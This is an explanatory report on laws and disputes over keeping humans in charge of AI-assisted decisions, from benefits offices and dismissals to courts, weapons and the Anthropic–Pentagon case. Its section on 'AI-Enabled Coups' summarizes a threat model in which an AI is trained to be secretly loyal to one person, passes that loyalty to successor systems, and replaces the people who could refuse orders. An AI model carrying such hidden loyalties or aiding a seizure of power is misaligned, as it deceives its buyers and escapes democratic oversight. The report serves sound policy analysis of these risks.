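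Almost everyone agrees that a person should tell a patient she is dying, but suppose such conversations fill only half an hour of a nurse's 12-hour shift. If the law reserved only those, one nurse could hold the conversations that now fall to 24, and the patient would hear the news from a nurse she had never met. Gates's father had carers who understood him because they looked after him day and night. Much of what people value in nursing seems to come from the routine work, so a legislature that reserves only the most emotional tasks may lose what made them worth reserving. Reserving the whole role and letting nurses use AI within it would avoid this, but would cost much more.

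### New York's LOADinG Act

New York has in practice reserved a large amount of work for people, though its legislature did not set out to. The New York State Senate's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act*, known as the LOADinG Act, started in June 2023 as a bill about how state agencies use automated systems to make decisions. According to the newsletter Byte Back, the act that eventually passed required agencies to have meaningful human review when they used such systems for certain functions, and to assess the systems' impact and send the assessments to the governor and legislature. StateScoop's *New York automation bill would limit state agency use of AI* adds that agencies would have had to disclose the systems publicly, including those already in use.

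The act's remaining part protected employees. *New York's LOADinG Act*, from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank critical of the law, finds that the bill had no employment provisions until its final amendment on 3 June 2024. Both houses passed it three days later, and the governor signed it on 21 December, according to Plural's *S 7543*.

The legislature then rewrote the act three times in 14 months:

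- On 14 February 2025 the governor signed an amendment that repealed most of the accountability rules. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S00822* (2025) lists what it contained: disclosure of "automated employment decision-making tools", an AI inventory kept by the state's technology office, and a guarantee that AI would not affect employees' rights under existing collective agreements.
- In December 2025 she signed an expansion. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* brought back a whole article on automated decisions in government, with disclosure and impact assessments.
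- In February 2026 another amendment repealed that article before it took effect, narrowed disclosure again, and extended the job protections to local government employees.

The original bill's disclosure rules covered systems that make decisions about members of the public. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026) covers only employment decision-making tools, which an employer uses on its own staff and applicants, so a system that refuses people benefits would not normally count. It asks local bodies to disclose their employment tools only "to the extent feasible".

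The job protections, by contrast, were expanded. According to the Manhattan Institute, an agency may not use an automated system if this leads to the "discharge, displacement or loss of position" of an employee. Nor may the system reduce employees' pay or take over duties they now perform. The rules first applied to state agencies and now bind nearly every public employer in New York, including counties, cities, towns, villages, school districts and public universities. But legislators dropped one protection, a bar on assigning future work to machines, before it took effect.

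If the benefits office were in New York, it couldn't hand document checking to an AI system, because its caseworkers already do that work. This would hold even if the office promised to keep every caseworker at full pay. But a system could presumably start reminding claimants about appointments, since nobody in the office does that now, and a new program with no staff might be able to automate everything from the start. Because protection depends on whether employees already do a task, opening the mail is protected as much as deciding whether a family loses its income. That makes sense if the aim is to protect livelihoods or union leverage, but not if it is to protect dignity or accountability.

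The Manhattan Institute argues that the law stops AI from doing almost any task that civil servants now do, and so prevents almost any gain in productivity. It cites a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose productivity rose by 14% on average with an AI assistant, with the largest gains among novices. In an experiment with professionals, AI cut the time spent on routine writing by about 40%. When the British government gave an AI assistant to 20,000 civil servants, they reported saving 26 minutes a day. The institute also cites an estimate that 84% of the British central government's complex but repetitive transactions, about 143 million a year, are highly automatable. Saving one minute on each would free 1,200 person-years of work.

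These gains are large, though the British 26 minutes is the civil servants' own estimate. More importantly, the customer-support agents, the professionals and the civil servants all kept doing their jobs, only faster with help. Whether the LOADinG Act forbids this depends on what counts as transferring a duty. If a caseworker asks an assistant to draft a letter and then corrects it, one could say that she still writes the letters or that the machine now does. If such drafting counts as a transfer, as it does on the institute's broad reading, New York has given up most of the gains in those studies. A narrower reading would allow many of them and mainly prevent the government from later using the saved time to cut posts. The institute expects unions to use the protections to challenge or delay new systems, and the ambiguity would help them.

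The unions say the law protects the public as well as staff. NYSUT (2025), the state's teachers' union, says governments already use AI to decide who is eligible for benefits, often without oversight or the knowledge of the people affected. It supported the expansion to keep AI from becoming the sole decision maker for services that millions of New Yorkers use. On the New York State Assembly's page for the act, Wayne Spence, president of the Public Employees Federation, objects to the unregulated spread of AI in state agencies and welcomes an official inventory of it.

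This is a good argument for disclosure and human review, but the legislature kept repealing those parts. It is not a reason to forbid an agency from automating its mail room. A better defense of such a ban would be that only staff with secure jobs can safely tell a minister that the system is wrong. Accounts differ on how much human review is left. NYSUT credits the February 2025 amendment with requiring it, while the Manhattan Institute reports that the legislature has since repealed the accountability requirements.

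The accountability rules had their own opponents. In Law360's *NY AI Regulation Bill May Impede Tax Dept. Operations*, Bill Comiskey, a former deputy commissioner at the state tax department, called the original bill "overkill" because the department would have had to assess so many analytical tools. Much of the bargaining took place in private, so outsiders can't be sure why one half of the act shrank while the other grew. It probably mattered that public employees have unions to defend their half, while benefit claimants are scattered and mostly don't know that a system is being used to judge them.

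### Laws that reserve a named function

Other legislatures have reserved a particular act for people rather than a whole job. Texas Senate Bill 815, in force since September 2025, covers reviewers who check for health insurers whether a treatment is medically necessary. They may not use an automated system to make a decision against the patient, even in part. They can still use one for administrative work and to detect fraud, and the ban doesn't cover approvals.

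Reserving only refusals for people leaves them fewer decisions to make. If a system would approve 90 requests out of 100, people need to decide only the other 10, where a mistake could leave a patient without treatment. The word "partly" will be harder to apply. A doctor who reads an AI summary of a patient's file before refusing a treatment has made the decision herself, but an omission in the summary may have determined the outcome.

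In August 2025, Illinois adopted a law reserving therapy, the work that first worried Weizenbaum, for people. The law bars AI systems from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions, though licensed therapists may use them for tasks such as scheduling. Rhode Island's S 2197 also deals with therapy, while Illinois Senate Bill 3702 deals with nursing, where legislators have to decide which of a much more varied set of tasks to reserve.

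A law that reserves a named function for people makes patients' entitlements clearer than New York's protection of existing duties does, but it saves few jobs. A Texas insurer could comply fully with the state's law and still dismiss everyone who used to handle approvals.

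## Using AI everywhere but leaving the decision to a person

A Texas health insurer may use AI for much of its work, but not to refuse a treatment. A broader compromise would let an organization use AI for any task, including recommending a refusal, as long as a person makes the final decision. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) surveyed US legislation and found many bills of this kind since 2025, mostly in fields such as healthcare, education and the public sector.

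The compromise keeps much of the time that AI saves. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office spends an hour on each claim, 50 minutes checking documents and 10 minutes deciding. If an AI system checks the documents, she can decide six claims an hour, and claimants wait less. But she can only work that fast if she trusts the system's checks. If she spends 20 minutes rechecking the documents for each claim, she gets through two claims an hour.

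Leaving the decision to a person also keeps someone answerable for it. A tribunal can ask the caseworker why she refused a claim, and her manager can discipline her if she was careless. A claimant can also tell her something the form had no box for, for example, that he missed an appointment because his daughter was being born.

However, the person who signs may take the blame for a failure she could not have prevented. Khan cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone". Organizations can end up in the same position. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, finds that large AI developers are far too free to pass liability on to the bodies that use their systems. The committee called for a new law, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports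 that the government made no commitments by its deadline to respond.

Leaving decisions to people preserves their formal authority better than their bargaining power. If AI lets a caseworker decide six claims an hour instead of one, 10 caseworkers can do the work of 60. Those 10 can still object to a bad order, but their ministry has far fewer people to persuade or replace.

### When a decision counts as automated

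Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a benefit or a loan. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

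The British version of Article 22 covers only decisions that are solely automated. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in the UK, points out that such review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is also one of the protections people get under the article. An organization that puts a person at the end of the process can therefore take the decision outside Article 22. The claimant then loses her right under that article to ask for a human, because a person has already reviewed her case. LOTI says review must be more than a token gesture, and that other laws often require review or transparency where Article 22 doesn't apply.

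In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting how likely she was to repay. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the agency answered only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, would have had no duty under Article 22, and the lender, which made the decision, could not have explained the score to the woman. Agencies can still produce credit scores under one of the exceptions, and the Court left it to the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid one.

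The judgment gives no percentage for how much reliance is too much. The reliance was easy to see in that case because the German court had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. It would be harder to tell whether an official who rarely departs from an AI system's recommendations relies on them too much, since she may simply agree with most of them.

The SCHUFA case also involved two separate companies. When a benefits office runs its own system, no outside agency is involved, so the question is whether the office's official really takes part in the decision. European data protection regulators have said that an organization cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

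LOTI says the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since loosened Britain's version of the rule, Article 22. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the act and the government's commercial outlook on AI had "decimated" people's protections, according to Computer Weekly.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act describes what a reviewer needs in more detail. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarizes the article as saying that overseers should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely, and that they should remain aware of automation bias. The text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya,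 also lets an overseer decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system.

Article 14 generally requires only that a person be able to step in, not that a person decide each case. The main exception is identifying people from biometric data such as their faces. According to the text on DATUREX, a German data protection site, nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this second check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

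The act's annex of high-risk uses includes AI systems that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. The preamble adds that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain a human activity. The annex also covers systems meant to influence election results or how people vote, but not campaign planning tools whose output voters never see. Human oversight protects voters less directly than it protects defendants, because a campaign's staff may fully understand its persuasion system and be able to stop it, but not want to.

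The list also covers systems that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and systems that employers use to decide on dismissals. A listed system is exempt if it doesn't profile people and doesn't materially influence the outcome, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. This exemption makes sense for software that sorts incoming mail, but is more doubtful for software that summarizes a claimant's file, where an omission could decide the claim.

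*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the act focuses on suppliers and does too little about how design and context cause automation bias. For example, a supplier can put a warning on the screen, but a benefits office using the system decides whether a caseworker has two minutes or twenty for a claim. The act does require the office to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and a court could perhaps read this requirement as including enough time.

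These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including those in justice, elections, employment and benefits. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a start date of 2 August 2028.

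### One dismissal under three designs

American bills describe the human role in many ways, from "involvement" to "affirmative review". Khan sorts most of them into three designs: simple human review, a worker's right to override the system, and rules that give more weight to a person's own evaluation. A single case, adapted from an example in National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, shows how they differ.

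Tom packs orders in a warehouse. He missed nine shifts in the spring while on legally protected leave to care for his mother. The personnel office approved the leave and put the approval letter in his file, but nobody entered the leave in the timecard system. An AI system that reads the timecards flags him for chronic absenteeism and recommends dismissal.

Simple human review requires someone to look at the recommendation before it takes effect. A 2025 Virginia law requires this kind of "human involvement" in important criminal justice decisions. If Tom's employer faced a similar rule, a manager could open the system's report, see nine absences and approve the dismissal in two minutes. Kentucky's law for public bodies requires review only for some uses or levels of risk. Khan finds that under some bills, a business doesn't have to disclose that it used AI if a person reviews the document.

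A right to override would let Tom's supervisor reject the recommendation. Khan calls this design "worker-in-command". A federal bill would let healthcare workers override a system when they judge that doing so is in their patient's best interest, and a California bill on critical infrastructure would give workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. Tom's supervisor can save his job if she remembers his leave, but if she started in July and has 60 people to manage, she may not know that anything is wrong.

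A supervisor also has to feel safe using her right to object. An employer could rate supervisors on how often they follow the system, and a supervisor with a poor rating might stop objecting. An earlier version of the infrastructure bill would have banned performance measures that push workers to accept a model's recommendations. Another California bill would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm.

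The third design requires the reviewer to gather evidence independently of the system. A Washington bill would bar schools from disciplining students based on an algorithm's predictions unless a person investigates independently and considers the context. Under such a rule, the reviewer would have to look beyond Tom's timecards. She would probably open his personnel file, find the letter and stop the dismissal, even if she had never met him. This might take an hour or two, so this design gives up the most of the time saved by AI.

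Independent evidence would help Tom less if he had missed the nine shifts because the only bus to the warehouse stopped running. An investigation would confirm the absences, but a supervisor with a right to override could decide that a good worker deserved another chance and put him on a later shift. Investigation is better at correcting factual errors, while a right to override leaves more room for judgment and mercy. A law can require both, and Khan notes that many bills of the third kind also give workers powers to override.

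### California's No Robo Bosses Act

Khan's main example of the third design in her August 2026 survey was California's Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. Legislators weakened the reviewer's task before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September.

Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025. He called its restrictions "overly broad" and objected that it required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The new law is narrower, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. SB 7 applied to nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and covered independent contractors. The new law's review rules apply only when an employer disciplines or dismisses an employee.

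The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It defines an automated decision system as a computational process whose score, classification or recommendation assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. The definition excludes ordinary tools such as calculators and spam filters. An employer may not use a covered system to infer protected characteristics, or to predict that a worker will exercise her legal rights and punish her for it. An employer also may not rely "solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone.

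If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person has to corroborate the decision. She can't approve the decision based on the output if she fails to corroborate it or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The law's suggested evidence includes personnel files, colleagues' reviews and witness interviews.

An early version of the bill required an independent investigation whenever the system's output helped with the decision, according to a California Legislature analysis. A later version required an investigation only when the employer relied primarily on the system. The enacted law drops the words "independent investigation" and lets the reviewer use either the data behind the system's output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information".

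The word "or" could decide Tom's case. His reviewer might check the nine absences against the same timecards the system read, find that they match, and approve the dismissal. A court might reject this, because corroborating something usually means supporting it with another source, and timecards that leave out approved leave are incomplete. But the reviewer has to notice that they are incomplete, and the enacted law doesn't clearly require her to check any other source.

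The notice Tom receives may protect him better than the review. His employer must tell him in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output. It must also give him someone to contact. He can ask for a meaningful description of the data about him that the system used. If the description lists nine unexplained absences, he can produce the letter approving his leave. Dismissing him for taking protected leave was already illegal, but the notice could help him find out what happened.

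An employer may try to avoid these duties by claiming that the system was only one factor among several. The law doesn't define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out. Once someone shows in a legal proceeding that the employer used a system, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps workers, but Tom would first have to learn that a system was used, and the law requires notice only if the employer relied primarily on it.

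Enforcement also weakened as the bill moved through the legislature. The successive versions on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed workers' right to sue under the act and a right to a copy of the last 12 months of data. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. An employer could easily spend that much on one careful investigation, though the authorities can also seek court orders and punitive damages.

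### Whether to use a system at all

All these rules assume that an organization has already decided to use AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that many state governments plan how to use a system without first deciding whether to use one. Adding a reviewer can be an expensive way to fix a system that an agency should never have bought. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. A person checking each accusation might have caught many of the errors, but before using the system on anyone, the state could also have tested whether it could detect fraud.

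The memo proposes four steps. An agency first works with the people affected to define the problem it wants to solve, and listens to any non-AI solutions they would prefer. It then publishes an assessment of the system's effectiveness, costs and risks, including whether meaningful human oversight is feasible. It goes ahead only if the public benefit "substantially outweighs" the potential harm. Finally, it evaluates the system within two years and regularly after that, and stops using it if the benefits no longer justify the harm.

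The third step favors leaving things as they are. A system that made slightly fewer mistakes than the caseworkers might fail the test, and some claimants would then get wrong decisions that the system would have avoided. A strict standard makes more sense for uses where mistakes are hard to reverse or the system gives the state new power over people. The memo would rule out some of these uses in advance, including social scoring, predictive policing and AI control over a person's life or liberty.

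Employers can also rule out certain uses of AI. *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance* (Sofi, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania's March 2025 agreement with a union representing nearly 10,000 state employees bars the use of AI in disciplinary decisions. Under that agreement, Tom's case would never have reached a reviewer.

When agencies make these judgments themselves, they can overlook risky systems. California requires a yearly inventory of the state's high-risk automated decision systems. The Federation of American Scientists memo notes that the state's technology department reported none, despite public examples of worrying systems at several agencies. The memo therefore recommends a public inventory of every AI system, whatever its risk level, and a way for people outside government to enforce the process.

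## Keeping public office and the use of force in human hands

If a benefits office ignores the rules on AI, a claimant can sue and a court can order the office to follow them. The order has little effect unless the police and the army back the court. Every other rule depends on who controls armed force, the courts and lawmaking, so some people who would let companies automate almost anything still want firm limits on the state's use of AI.

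### The power to refuse

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. To complete the coup, they needed the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed on the third day.

Rulers have always needed soldiers to shoot, police to make arrests and clerks to cancel passports. These people seldom have to refuse openly, because a ruler who expects them to refuse may never give the order. If AI systems could do their jobs, rulers would no longer need their cooperation.

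Suppose an illegal order needs ten unit commanders to carry it out, and each has a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If copies of one AI model command all ten units, they will probably all respond the same way. If they do, and the model also has a 20% chance of refusing, the order has an 80% chance of success. Real commanders are less independent than this, since each may wait for another to refuse first, but one open refusal can also encourage others.

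Refusing orders doesn't always serve the public. A general who disobeys an elected president may be defending the constitution or planning a coup, and armies have carried out most modern coups. An AI-run force that reliably refused illegal orders from anyone would be safer than a human army. But it is hard to decide who should write and check its instructions, and what it should do when the law is unclear, such as when two people claim to have won the presidency.

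### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report that the research nonprofit Forethought published in April 2025. They argue that once AI systems are more broadly capable than people, a tiny group or even one person could seize power, including in an established democracy, and they describe three ways to do it.

The simplest way to use AI to seize or keep power is to replace the people who might refuse to help. Today, a president who lost an election and wanted to stay in office would have to win over generals, police chiefs and officials. If AI systems under her control flew the drones, guarded the ministries and ran the payment systems, she would not need those people's help.

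A senior person at an AI company might also train a system to be secretly loyal to him while it appears to serve its buyers. The army might test the system, find nothing wrong and install it in military robots, which could later carry out his coup. If AI systems help to build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.

Officials or executives could become strong enough to take over by keeping the most capable AI systems to themselves and using them for hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design.

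Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and give several parties access to the most capable ones so that nobody has a monopoly. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If three independent models commanded the ten units in the example instead of one, and each had a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that all the units obeyed would fall from 80% to 51%.

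The report is a forecast about systems more capable than today's. Replacing an army would take years, and soldiers and legislators could object while the government still needed them. But each step might look like ordinary modernization, and often it would be. For example, a drone that replaces a pilot may save the pilot's life.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement. Diella had begun as an assistant that helped people obtain official documents on e-Albania, the government's online services platform. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. The government gave no details of how people would supervise it or prevent others from manipulating it.

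Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens, which implies that they must be human. The presidential decree on the new cabinet got around this by making Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister, Diella. Legally, then, Diella looks more like a project of Rama's than a fellow minister, and he is accountable for it. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that the opposition Democratic Party still called the appointment unconstitutional.

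Supporters have a serious case. Albania has a long history of procurement scandals and must reduce corruption to join the EU, which it hopes to do by 2030. Rama points out that Diella has no personal interests and needs neither sleep nor pay. It could check bids overnight and give identical bids the same score. MIR Online quotes Andi Hoxhaj, an anti-corruption expert at King's College London, who thinks a tool that might reduce corruption is worth exploring.

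However, much of the corruption in a tender can happen before anyone scores a bid. Suppose an official writes the specification for a new road so that only his friend's company can meet it. An AI system could then compare the bids without error and still award the contract to the friend. The result might even be harder to challenge than before, because the town could say that the system can't be bribed. The system's honesty also depends on the people who build and configure it. 24 Orë's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* relays a report by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, that the agency that created Diella is itself under investigation over rigged tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. An investigation doesn't prove either charge,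 but it makes it hard to take the system's honesty on trust.

Diella seems to have decided much less than Rama promised. In an undated official statement, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister says she aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. This suggests that an AI minister was not already awarding every contract. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that Diella presented a new model of centralized procurement in a video message in November 2026. Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to handle a range of procurement processes.

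He also said that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. If Albania keeps this promise, these checks may do more against corruption than the ministerial title. A losing bidder could look for a specification that only one company could meet. But human ministers could have offered the same access, and it is useful only if somebody has the power to cancel a bad award.

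### Judges and lawmakers

China encourages its courts to use AI but leaves rulings to human judges. The Supreme People's Court said in a December 2022 opinion that AI may assist judges but may not replace them, however far the technology advances. A judge may treat the system's output only as a reference, remains responsible for the ruling, and can stop using the system at any time. The EU's AI Act similarly leaves the final decision to people.

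The same opinion encourages courts to use software that warns when a ruling departs from those in similar cases. Two people who steal the same amount in the same circumstances should get similar sentences, even in different cities, and the warnings can help with that. They may also expose a judge who took a bribe. But a judge who has to explain herself to her superiors whenever she ignores a warning may follow the pattern even when it is wrong.

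In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to track the effects of laws, suggest changes and help write new ones. The government expects this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. People would still enact the laws. A system that found contradictory licensing rules would spare businesses a lot of trouble.

Speed has a drawback in lawmaking that it doesn't have at the benefits office. When a bill takes a year, the people it would hurt have time to find out, organize and demand changes. Whoever drafts a bill also gains influence. A parliament with its own expert staff could use AI to write rival drafts, which might strengthen the parliament. The UAE's federal assembly is mainly advisory, so faster drafting there mostly helps the executive.

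### Nuclear weapons and Directive 3000.09

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty. It does not define human control, and neither country agreed to inspections.

The statement also covers only the decision. If an AI warning system reported incoming missiles and left a president eight minutes to respond, she alone could still order a launch, but she would have no time to check whether the missiles existed. The 2022 US *Nuclear Posture Review* goes further by committing the country to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to informing the president's decision and carrying it out.

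For other weapons, the main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023. SlashGear's *Mixing AI And The Military Can Be Dangerous* quotes it as saying that weapons should let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, though many people think it does. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them, but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

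Some of this flexibility is reasonable. The Navy's Phalanx gun, which defends ships, can identify a target and wait for permission to fire, or fire automatically. A sailor may have no time to approve each shot at an approaching missile, so the crew must instead judge when to switch on the automatic mode. That is easier to defend on the open sea than in a city, where the gun might hit a passenger plane or a family in a car. The word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon decide how much human judgment each case needs, and the Pentagon can also rewrite the directive.

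### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over that freedom began in the fall of 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the uncontested facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. When they discussed a further deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

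Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also said AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in the two uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful uses to allow. Thayer (2026) defends this position for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government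 and decline its business, but argues that the military can't make plans that depend on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (now titled Secretary of War) told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second implies that national security depends on it.

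Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no defense contractor could do business with it. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

Anthropic won in California on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism without first giving it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which requires that "an adversary" might commit sabotage or subversion. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked but could not impose such sweeping penalties.

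On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

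Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could perhaps call any major AI company a supply chain risk, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. But a military that can't predict when its software will refuse has a real problem, even if the supplier means well.

Both rulings stood in November 2026. The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but doesn't ban it from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will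 probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute suggests that the power to refuse may pass from soldiers to the companies that supply the machines. A company is a poor substitute because soldiers at least know their orders, whereas Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic is also unelected. Buying from several suppliers would protect the state from one company's secret loyalty, but it also made this refusal easier to get around, since Hegseth could turn to vendors with fewer objections.

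### The AI Guardrails Act

Congress could set the limits by law instead of leaving them to a company or the Pentagon. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. According to CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*, the act would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization, using AI to spy on Americans, and using AI to launch nuclear weapons.

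The first two bans resemble the restrictions that Anthropic had refused to drop, and they cover things the Pentagon had said it didn't want to do. Officials may still object to a law against something they don't plan to do, because it also limits their successors and lets courts help decide what counts as human authorization. Congress was also divided over how to treat the companies. Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026) reports that a House amendment to protect technology firms from retaliation when they limit risky uses of their products failed along party lines.

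By the summer, senators were working on similar limits in the annual defense bill. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). By July, a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Wilbanks and Chappell, in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), welcomed the Senate's efforts but saw important gaps in their protections for civilians. The guardrails were still a proposal in October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include them in the defense bill for 2027.

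### Where agreement is easier, and where checking is hard

Limits on AI in nuclear launch have two advantages over limits on AI in office work. They have to bind only the nine states with nuclear weapons, rather than millions of employers. Keeping a person in charge of a launch also has almost no downside, while a benefits office that stops using automated document checks spends most of an hour longer on every claim.

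Leaders also have a selfish reason to agree, since none of them wants a machine to start a nuclear war without their approval. But a president who insists on making the nuclear decision herself may be happy with police drones that carry out any order she gives. Leaders are therefore likely to accept limits that protect their power more readily than limits that restrain it, even though the limits that restrain it matter most for preventing a coup.

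An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that chooses its own targets can keep fighting without it. An army that gives up such drones may lose battles to one that doesn't, so each side will want proof that the other has given them up too.

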